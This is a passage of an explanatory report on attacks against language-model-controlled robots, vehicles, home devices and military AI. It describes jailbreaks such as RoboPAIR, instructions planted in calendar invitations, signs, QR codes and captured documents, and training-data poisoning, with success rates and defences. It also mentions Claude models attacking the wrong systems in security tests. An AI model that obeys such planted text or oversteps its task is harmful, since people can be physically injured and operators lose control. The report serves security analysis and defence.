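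Claude Code also had a classifier approving its commands when Milanov and Khlaaf got it to run their disguised program. They tested a coding agent with earlier models, so their result doesn't contradict the browser test, but it is a reason not to rely too much on such classifiers.

It seems reasonable to call the problem nearly solved for ordinary browsing with a leading model, strong safeguards and no power to do anything irreversible. Attackers would now need to be very good to succeed, and most on the open web have been clumsy. Some models on the market are much more vulnerable. In FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, 50.0% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that attacks work, but that doesn't explain why some models did so much worse than others.

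A low success rate also gives less protection when one attack reaches many agents. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on Gray Swan's smaller set was 0.2%. If that rate held for a malicious page that 100,000 agents read, the page would hijack about 200 of them, and the attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which ones.

A government's intelligence service can learn which system its target uses, build a copy and rehearse attacks in private, as OpenAI did with the vending machine. The target would then see only the attempt that had worked in rehearsal, so the risk of detection would protect it much less. Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of the same kind. A wealthy state could afford this, though few criminals could.

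No published test measures what a state attacker could do. It would have to practise on commercial models, through accounts that the companies can monitor and close, or on free models whose weaknesses may not carry over to the target. Both are obstacles, but Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude accounts in 2025 before Anthropic caught them.

An operator who expects this kind of enemy should look at how many scenarios an attacker broke rather than how many attempts succeeded. An attacker trained on older models broke 4 out of 40 scenarios against a coding agent running Opus 5 with its probes on.

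## 2024 to 2026: robots, vehicles and household devices

The vending machine that GPT-Red attacked could sell things too cheaply, but companies have also connected language models to machines that could hurt people. The Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, went on sale in July 2023. In one mode, it sends spoken requests to an OpenAI model and carries out the model's answer. Google's Gemini assistant can operate the boiler and windows in a user's home. An adversary must meet the same four conditions to redirect one of these machines as to redirect an email assistant, but the damage may be physical.

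### How a language model moves a machine

In many of these machines the language model is a planner. Engineers give it a fixed list of commands, such as going to a named place, sitting down or taking a picture. The Go2's list had 24 commands. The model receives a request and a description of the surroundings, perhaps a map or a camera image, and writes a plan using these commands. Ordinary software then works out how to drive the motors for each one.

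A vision-language-action model has no such list. It takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs the movements directly.

An adversary who redirects a planner can only make the robot do what its commands allow. But commands that are harmless on their own can add up to something harmful. Stepping back, crouching, taking a picture and reporting who is in it together amount to spying on someone. The plan exists as text before the robot moves, so the operator can have another program check it first.

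A vision-language-action model produces no written plan, so a safeguard has to check the movements themselves. The model can also be attacked without words. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists a printed patch that draws the model's attention away from its task, and a form of tampering that persists after the robot's owner retrains the model. Researchers have tested both attacks in simulation and in the real world. This kind of model and the kind that writes plans may both also read and follow any writing their cameras pick up.

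### RoboPAIR

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that writes requests to get round a robot's refusals. An attacking language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. Two more models score the answer from one to ten. One rates how harmful it is, and the other rates whether the robot could run it. The attacking model receives the scores and tries again, up to ten times.

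The second score matters because a harmful answer is useless to the attacker if the robot can't execute it. An earlier program, designed for chatbots, lacked this check and often used commands that the robot didn't have.

The team tested three systems. Dolphins is an NVIDIA driving model that looks at short video clips and suggests what a car should do. The Jackal is a small wheeled robot, which the team ran with GPT-4o as its planner. The third was the Go2. For each system, the team chose seven harmful acts and tried each one five times. The acts for the car included running into pedestrians or a bus and driving off a bridge. The acts for the robots were colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit, spying on people, finding weapons, entering a forbidden zone, knocking shelves onto someone, and delivering or placing an imaginary bomb.

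| System | What the attacker had access to | Plain request | Asked again with less detail | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Everything, including the model's weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal with GPT-4o | The model, its instructions and the design, but not the lower-level controls | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

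The Dolphins result is the weakest evidence, because an attack succeeded if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, whereas the Go2 robot had to carry out the act. The team prepared the Go2 attacks in advance on OpenAI's models, using hidden instructions that the robot had recited when asked.

Robey and colleagues hardly needed RoboPAIR, because after the robot refused to deliver a bomb, they could ask it to walk forward a metre and sit down, and it usually did. They conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to trick them. That seems a little harsh, since a robot has to obey ordinary movement commands to be useful. But the test shows that refusing harmful-sounding requests gives little protection when the same movement can be requested in harmless words.

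The attacker in these tests was the person giving the robot its commands, which makes RoboPAIR a jailbreak. A robot's owner who wants to hurt someone has simpler ways to do it. The result matters more for robots that take orders from anyone nearby, because it suggests that an adversary whose words reached the model faced few other obstacles.

### The calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used meeting invitations to control devices in a home from outside. They put instructions in the title of an invitation and sent it to one of their own Google accounts, which stood in for a victim's. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, but didn't switch on the boiler until the user thanked it. Other invitations made it open the windows or turn on the lights.

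Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and the home, and only a central model could start either one. But the calendar agent had to pass the calendar's contents to the central model, and those contents included the planted text.

The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Google users can choose to accept invitations only from people they know, which would stop many strangers but not a former friend or an ex-partner.

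Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini, most of which targeted data rather than devices, and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They rated opening a window as more serious than switching on a boiler because a burglar could climb in. These ratings are judgements about what could happen, since the researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts and in their own surroundings.

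The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025. Before they published in August, Google added classifiers to detect planted instructions, stricter handling of links and more requests for the user's confirmation. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to open a window. Confirmation is probably the most dependable of the three changes for household devices, because a user generally knows whether they want a window open, while a classifier has to recognise attacks that its designers may never have seen.

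### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

A machine with a camera can pick up instructions without anyone sending it a message. The stickers that misled Tesla's lane-keeping software had no words on them, but a model that understands language can read instructions written on a sign.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who could display a sign but couldn't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker knew the model's task and instructions, and could practise on the same model beforehand. A search program tried different wordings and colours for the sign on a set of pictures and kept whatever worked across many of them.

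They tested this on three tasks:

- In an emergency landing, a drone has to choose the safer of two roofs. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded one.
- In driving, a car waits while pedestrians cross. The attacker wants it to move off or turn.
- In tracking, a police drone looks for a particular patrol car. The attacker writes on a different car so that the drone follows it instead.

They also printed signs for a small real vehicle that had stopped behind another one. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model chose what the attacker wanted. They tried each prepared sign once per picture, on pictures the search program had not seen. InternVL is a smaller model that anyone can download.

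| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the one ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes without any sign, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of these mistakes by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it is better at reading. If so, a more capable model could be easier to redirect this way unless its developer also trains it to ignore what it reads.

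GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one, it wrote that the small vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

A handwritten sign would often fail. In the landing task, a black and white sign with well-chosen words worked 25.5% of the time on GPT-4o, and adjusting the colours as well raised this to 72.8%. Good colours with badly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to do some testing beforehand, but doesn't need much equipment.

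Of the three original tasks, tracking had the highest success rate on GPT-4o, but that result is also the least surprising. The writing on the decoy car falsely identified it as the one the police wanted, rather than giving the drone an instruction, and false markings would fool many people too. A drone that ignored every written instruction would still make this mistake, but checking something else, such as the number plate, could prevent it.

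### Robots in 2026

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested a simpler attack, a printed note on a table. They photographed a workspace with three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables, and asked models to plan how a robot arm should put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. They used 20 different notes, and the attacker couldn't revise a note that failed. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

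The arm never moved, although the survey of robot attacks lists this as a real-robot test. The 1,800 trials per model covered only about 180 different cases, each repeated ten times. The repeats add little evidence because the team set the models to answer as predictably as possible.

Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked, but notes disguised as orders from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had phrased the task. On Gemini, the notes worked about twice as often when the user spelled out the full sorting rule as when the user simply named the basket, partly because the full version gave the notes a rule to replace.

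In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. Some of these decisions were understandable. A warehouse worker who finds a notice that a bin is out of use will probably use another bin. But the worker can also ask a colleague where the notice came from, and the models in this test could not.

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore any writing in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate conversation cut it to 4.1% and 2.9%. Blanking out all writing before the model saw the picture cut it to zero, but this would make a robot useless for tasks that require reading, such as sorting medicines. All three defences were tested against the same fixed notes, and this kind of test has made many software defences look much stronger than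 they were. Blanking out the writing seems the most likely to withstand a determined attacker, as long as the text detector finds everything the model can read.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated attacks on a moving robot. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, the team attacked a Go2 running two Google robotics models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, using only its camera and microphone. Speech near the robot made it behave more aggressively. Its behaviour also changed markedly after it read a QR code that contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump at them.

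BT6 also described cases in which earlier input made the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. An operator who notices the problem may therefore be unable to end it by telling the robot to stop. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible with recent models but not how reliable it is.

Written text can also mislead vision-language-action models. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by the security company VicOne at a Taiwanese security conference in June 2026. VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When someone put a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, the robot started punching. The flyer only made the robot choose the wrong one of two responses it had already been taught.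 VicOne also has an interest in making robots look vulnerable.

Outside demonstrations, there seems to be no confirmed case of a malicious outsider using words to redirect a robot. None of the studies that report success rates tested the models that best resisted planted text in 2026. Those models may resist printed signs better than GPT-4o did, but their published results come from tests of software agents.

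### Robots taken over without persuasion

Some alarming robot videos don't involve anyone talking an AI system into anything. In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that Unitree's robots use to join a Wi-Fi network. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gave an attacker complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

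Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity AI* that the robot would run commands hidden in the Wi-Fi details it received, and that every unit used the same secret keys. Like SQL injection, this is a mistake programmers know how to correct. Until they do, the shared keys make every robot as easy to take over as the first, and an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without human help.

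*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) records the flaw as CVE-2025-35027 and reports large differences in security between manufacturers. It describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the usual security benchmark and Unitree's robots as having serious flaws that affect whole fleets.

A year later, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain full control of a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. One of them began over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to anyone with a valid account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed that in July 2026, which stopped the Bluetooth attack from working as Laflamme had demonstrated it. But The Hacker News could not confirm which version of the robot's own software, if any, fixed the underlying flaws.

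A hacked robot can look just like one that someone has talked into violence. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. A colleague of Qu's said the attack bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly.

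A persuaded model can still use only its own commands, and any check between the model and the motors still applies. An intruder with full control of the robot's computer can remove both limits, so even a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would not have stopped Qu.

One robot can have both weaknesses. heise's *39C3* describes a talk in December 2025 in which researchers took remote control of a Unitree G1 without its pairing password and also manipulated its language model with spoken sentences. Unitree said it could fix the remote-control flaw only in its next generation of hardware, although a software update can usually fix an ordinary flaw without retraining a model.

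### RoboGuard

Robey and colleagues' tests showed that the same movement can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Some of the same researchers then built a safeguard that takes the surroundings into account. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, call it RoboGuard. It works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules, such as not harming people and not blocking exits, and describes what the robot can do.
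2. As the robot moves around, a separate language model combines these rules with the robot's current map. If the map shows a person in the hallway, this model might conclude that the robot must stay out of the hallway.
3. It writes that conclusion in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. The rule about the hallway could be G ¬hallway, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not".
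4. Ordinary software compares the robot's plan with these rules. If they conflict, it produces a new plan that obeys the rules and keeps as much of the original as it can.

The second model never receives the user's request, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly. CaMeL, the software defence, keeps untrusted text away from its planning model. RoboGuard goes further by assuming that the attacker may already control the planner.

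Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, in simulation and in the real world. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under jailbreak attacks from 92% to less than 2.5%. When nobody was attacking, it did not reduce the robot's performance on safe plans. They also report that it withstood attacks designed with knowledge of how it worked.

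This is probably the best evidence so far that a robot can stay fairly safe even when its planner is easy to fool. But RoboGuard depends on the robot's map being accurate. A misleading sign might make the robot mistake a person for a coat stand, and then the rule against hitting people would not apply. RoboGuard also needs a plan that it can translate into logic, which a vision-language-action model doesn't provide.

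### What hardware changes

The Five Eyes agencies' advice to prefer reversible actions helps little with a machine heavy enough to injure someone, because even a short movement may cause a collision that nobody can reverse. With a hijacked software agent, an operator can often limit the damage afterwards by restoring deleted files from a backup or reversing a payment.

Machines also act too quickly for some of the usual checks. A member of staff can approve an email before it is sent, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 21 metres in the second and a half a supervisor might need to notice a mistake and react. Having a second model check each plan is practical for an arm sorting fruit, but in traffic the answer could easily come too late.

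The wording of a command is also a poor guide to its danger. A filter can recognise a request to build a bomb, whoever makes it, but "walk forward" is dangerous only in some situations, such as at the top of a staircase with someone in the way. Judging the command requires information about where the robot is and what is around it.

Refusing isn't always safe, either. A chatbot can refuse a jailbreak without doing harm, but a car that stops on a level crossing is in danger, and a search drone that stops searching has done what the adversary wanted.

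### Limits that words can't change

Some protection doesn't require the model to make good decisions. A speed limit reduces the harm from any bad movement, whatever caused it. The energy of a moving object is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 15-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has 67.5 joules of energy. At 1 metre per second it has 7.5, a ninth as much, and people have longer to get out of its way. The cost is that the robot takes three times as long to get anywhere.

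Safety limits have to be placed where the model can't change them. The Go2 could avoid obstacles, but its model had a command that turned this off, and Robey and colleagues used it to make the robot walk into things. BT6 also reported a command in the Go2's software that turns off obstacle avoidance, and another whose name refers to attacking people. A manufacturer could remove both from the model's list of commands without retraining the model.

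A shorter list of commands helps only if the remaining ones can't do much harm. The Jackal's planner couldn't alter its sensors or bypass its commands, but RoboPAIR still succeeded every time because the attacks only needed the robot to move around and inspect things. The benefit is clearer in a home. An assistant that can switch the lights on and off but can't open windows or unlock doors is of little use to a burglar, though its owner has to open the windows by hand.

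A physical stop button that cuts power to the motors works even when an intruder controls the software. But someone has to be close enough to press it, which could be dangerous if the robot is swinging its fists, and by then it may already have hit someone. Cutting power to a drone in flight would make it fall, so a drone needs a safe way to land that doesn't depend on the language model. In Burbano and colleagues' emergency landing test, the language model chose the roof to land on.

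## 2025 to 2026: military systems

Armed forces now use many of the kinds of AI that earlier attackers targeted, including chatbots, agents that search files, and vehicles that steer by camera. A hostile government has far more money and patience than the people who bargained with a car dealer's chatbot. But attackers can use words to influence only some of these systems, and mostly not armed drones, which people tend to worry about most.

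### What armed forces use

Much of the AI in the US military does office work. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, has reached 1.5 million users, as Nichols reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). The Army is also experimenting with COA-GPT, a planning tool that officers can direct by drawing on a shared map, according to its article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

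The Maven Smart System, which relies on Palantir's technology, helps commanders choose targets and brings intelligence together on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. A user can select a target, see which weapons are nearby and compare how long each would take to strike. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

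In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves.

The Army also wants agents that fight on computer networks. Project Griffin, a pilot programme, would defend the Army's networks by reading their sensors and blocking intruders. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes plans for a protection team made up entirely of agents. Another planned programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, would attack the enemy's networks.

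Drones and driverless trucks mostly use narrower software. A vision model might recognise a vehicle, or keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. It is trained to classify images rather than follow written instructions, so it would process an order painted on a roof as just another visual pattern. An adversary could make it misclassify an image, as researchers did with stickers on a stop sign, but could not use words to give it a new goal. That would change if armies added language models to drones, as Unitree did to its robot dog.

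The table assumes that the agents run on language models, as most current agents do.

| System | What it works on | Could an enemy's words redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Office chatbots | Documents and messages from staff | Yes, if a document came from outside |
| Agent Network | Intelligence and operational systems | Yes, through captured or intercepted text |
| Cyber defence agents | Feeds from network sensors | Possibly, because intruders choose some of the text that computers log |
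| Cyber attack agents | The enemy's computers | Yes |
| Maven's vision models | Satellite and drone video | No, but altered scenes could mislead them |
| Most drones and driverless trucks | Cameras and other sensors | No, but altered scenes could mislead them |

### Text planted in captured material

Suppose a brigade captures an enemy headquarters and finds 40,000 documents in a language that few of its analysts read. An AI agent translates them all, picks out the 200 that look most important and summarises those. One document contains a paragraph instructing the agent to treat anything about a certain bridge as routine.

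An enemy can easily get that paragraph to the agent. Intelligence services work hard to collect what their enemies write, so the enemy can leave a laptop behind or send a message on a channel it knows they monitor.

The agent may well ignore the paragraph, since the best commercial models of 2026 resist most planted instructions. But a classified network may run an older model, because each new one needs approval first. The enemy probably wouldn't see what happened to the laptop, so it would have to rehearse on a copy of the system and guess which model the brigade used.

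If the agent does follow the paragraph, the damage depends on what the agent can do. It would have trouble sending secrets to the enemy from a network with no outside connection. But it needs no special permission to hide the documents about the bridge, because deciding what to leave out is its job.

The analysts who read the 200 summaries are the last safeguard. They can check a strange claim against the original document, but they can't tell from the summaries that a document is missing. If the agent hid ten documents about the bridge among the 39,800 it discarded, and the analysts read 100 of those at random, they would have about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. An ordinary keyword search for the bridge's name would find every document that mentions it and couldn't be persuaded to skip any, but someone would have to think of searching for that bridge.

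ECHOTRIBBLE, Army Cyber Command's planned system of autonomous AI agents, would be much more exposed. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Army documents describing agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Biddle's article, compares the software to a computer worm that moves silently from device to device until it finds its target.

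An AI agent sent to attack an enemy's network passes through computers the enemy controls, so the enemy can plant whatever text it likes there. Unlike an enemy who plants text on a laptop and leaves it behind, this one can also see what the agent does next. The agent already carries the tools to do damage, and its supervisors may have trouble watching it closely while it hides inside a foreign network. The enemy might therefore try to convince the agent that its target is on somebody else's computer, perhaps in a neutral country.

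Nobody outside the programme knows how well ECHOTRIBBLE would resist this. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing accidental damage. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He was concerned that agents might attack the wrong systems without any enemy's help, as Claude models did in Anthropic's security tests. Biddle calls the programme nascent, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that the Army has picked a bid.

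### False facts that mislead a targeting aid

An enemy can also mislead an army without giving its software any instructions. In 1943, British intelligence deceived Germany about where the Allies would land by putting forged letters on a corpse and letting it wash ashore in Spain. Software that processes documents faster than people can will also spread a convincing forgery more quickly.

A targeting aid is always exposed to this because it analyzes things the enemy controls. The enemy can park an inflatable tank under a drone's flight path or broadcast radio messages from an empty field. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the altered bill.

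Comparing several sources can help a great deal if they are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a decoy fools the video software 30% of the time, a thermal camera 30% of the time and the people listening to radio traffic 30% of the time. If these errors are independent, the decoy will fool all three

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the time. But an enemy who expects all three checks will heat the decoy and put a radio next to it, so the errors will tend to occur together. Sources can also look independent when they aren't. Three of Maven's feeds might repeat the same intercepted message, and software that counts them as three confirmations will be too confident.

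An enemy can trick an army into wasting a missile much more easily than into hitting a victim the enemy chooses. The enemy owns its decoys and can make them look however it likes. To get an army to attack its own troops or a hospital, the enemy has to change how someone else's vehicles or building appear, perhaps by transmitting military radio traffic from nearby. That would be much more serious, and it takes far more knowledge of how the army picks its targets.

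Agent Network can do harm through its advice, like the shopping assistants influenced by a seller's text. A commander makes the decision, but if every option rests on the same false report, the commander can reject the worst and still choose a bad one. The faster the system produces options, the less time people have to question the report.

### Poisoned training data

The planted paragraph and the inflatable tank are used against a model the army has already deployed. Data poisoning begins earlier. Until recently there was some reason to think larger models would be harder to poison, because if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, they would need more documents for a larger model.

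In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a certain phrase was followed by gibberish, then checked whether the trained models produced gibberish when given the phrase.

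A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was more than 20 times the size of the smallest model's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents a model encountered rather than their share of its training text.

A government could easily publish 250 web pages. But the behaviour planted in this experiment, responding to a secret phrase with nonsense, was about the simplest possible. It stops the model working only for a moment, and anyone reading the output would notice. Souly and colleagues did not establish that so few documents could plant something more useful to an enemy, such as overlooking a type of missile launcher, or that the result would hold for the much larger models that the leading companies sell. They also put the documents straight into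 the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would have to get past the developer's filters. Even if the pages got through, the planted behaviour might fade during the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

An attacker would also need to show the phrase to the model once it was in use, for example by putting it in a document that they expected the army to capture. The behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted might then disable a translation tool at a chosen moment. That could matter in a battle, but it wouldn't turn the tool against its operators.

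Besides planting material on the public web, an enemy could break into systems directly. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, formerly the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, points to Chinese hackers who have entered systems with stolen passwords. Such intruders could try to alter the output of AI that the military already uses, or break into the companies that train it. This would take more skill than publishing web pages, but an intruder inside a supplier could choose exactly what to plant and might not have to get it past filters.

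Armies could face a related problem with the vision models they train themselves. The enemy controls how its vehicles look, so it has some influence over what a model learns from pictures of them. If it painted the same mark on every vehicle of one type, a model might come to rely on the mark and miss the vehicles once the enemy removed it. This is speculation, but image classifiers are known to rely on patterns their designers never intended.

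Tests before deployment can easily miss a planted behaviour, because a poisoned model acts normally until the trigger phrase appears in its input. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Captain Scott Pleasants of the US Army Reserve recommends that the military also require a verifiable record of where a model's training data and weights came from. This is practical for a small model trained on the Army's own pictures, but would be very hard for a commercial language model trained on a large part of the internet.

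### What officers have warned of

In late 2025, Defense News published a story by Aliya Sternstein in which current and former officers warn that enemies will use prompt injection against military chatbots. Several websites have carried the warning, but their copies all trace back to this story. Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, says in the story that a successful attack would be "like having a spy in your ranks".

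Caspi knows the subject well, since the security company he co-founded had recently found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot. The company would also benefit if organisations worried about such flaws. The attacks in the story were demonstrations on civilian products, not military systems.

The story also describes a September 2025 exercise in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" a team of human defenders, according to Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard. The AI won even though the organisers let the defenders watch its network traffic. This is evidence that AI can attack quickly, but nobody in the exercise turned an AI against its operators. Slonopas said he was confident in the Army's defensive tools and worried more about power stations and factories.

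Pleasants expects enemies to study military AI as patiently as Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, studied the control systems of Ukraine's power grid. In 2022 Sandworm used the grid's own software to trip its circuit breakers. His prediction seems likely, but Sandworm broke into those systems, while an enemy can plant text for an AI to read without breaking in. Pleasants also calls American military AI largely undefended but cites no test of it. Kurtz (2025), in *AI Hacking*, warns more generally of poisoned data and hostile inputs but describes no case of either in military use.

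The people buying the agents have made more specific complaints. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber operations, said in August 2026 that vulnerable agents moving around the Army's networks would leave it more exposed than before, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. The military can restrict what an agent reads and does only if it knows that the agent exists. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon told Defense One, for *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, that many offices were building their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

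### Closed networks, signed orders and human approval

Officers often reply that classified networks have no connection to the internet, so a stranger can't reach them. That isolation stops most of the attacks that worked on civilian products. It also makes theft much harder, because stolen data has no easy way out, and it keeps the attacker from learning whether an attempt worked.

Armies deliberately bring the enemy's words onto closed networks. Someone carries in a captured laptop, or an intercept arrives through an approved feed. Suppliers also send in software updates and new models. A closed network therefore does much more to limit what a misled agent can do than to limit what it reads.

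An operator can divide the network further. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a commercial model can use. Caspi compares a hijacked model in such a system to an insider who is stuck in one room and can't carry anything out. The comparison is a good one, but the same restriction also stops an agent from connecting reports from many sources when that is its job.

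Another reply is that militaries authenticate their orders. The sender's computer uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each message, which lets the receiver check that the message came from the key's owner and that nobody has changed it. This is a strong defence against forged commands, because a machine that accepts only signed orders will reject a stranger's radioed orders, however persuasive they are.

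Signing an order doesn't authenticate the material a machine reads while carrying it out. A machine with a signed order to find the enemy's artillery has to look at whatever the enemy has put in the fields. Signatures also fail if planted text misleads an agent that has permission to issue orders itself. The false order will carry a valid signature, so the units that receive it will have less reason to doubt it. Intruders with stolen credentials can also issue false orders with valid signatures.

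The US military relies most on human approval. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told an audience in August 2026 that people were responsible for every decision about risk, DefenseScoop reported. He said this was true "right now, today", but other officials are already discussing how it might change. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said defensive agents might one day respond without a human operator.

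Human approval works well when the person approving has another way to find out what is happening. An officer who can ask a patrol whether there are tanks in the wood may stop a bad strike. If the officer can only look at the same screen, they are checking whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, and it will even if the enemy has corrupted that evidence. Human approval also failed to stop a crew from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, when nobody had misled the system.

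Project Griffin's safeguards don't depend on anyone recognising a lie. The Army wants a full record of what each agent does, an "undo" function to reverse its commands, and a master switch that stops the more serious pending actions within seconds. If an intruder fakes an attack from one of the Army's own supply computers and the agent cuts that computer off, the supply office will complain and someone can reverse the block, but a missile strike can't be undone.

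### What testing has found

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme to replace some of these arguments with evidence. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a team that attacks the military's own AI under realistic conditions.

DARPA explains in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that it is doing this because researchers usually attack AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see how the model works. This is a fair criticism of most of the research so far. On a battlefield, an altered picture might be covered in mud or seen from the wrong side, so a laboratory success rate could overstate the danger. It could also understate it, because a real enemy can combine methods, such as jamming one sensor and fooling another.

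Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, described the plan in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, the teams spend nine months attacking driverless ground vehicles, then repeat the exercise with drones. They look for weaknesses in the sensors, radio links, training data and model. Bastian thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model alone.

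DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results yet. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so some findings may not exist until 2028. DARPA may also keep the most useful ones secret. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" and notes that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings.

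SABER concentrates on what Bastian called classic machine learning because, he said, industry was neglecting it and already testing language models. Even complete results would therefore leave out much of this section's subject. They should show how easily an enemy can mislead a driverless truck's vision system, but are unlikely to show whether text in a captured document can redirect Agent Network.

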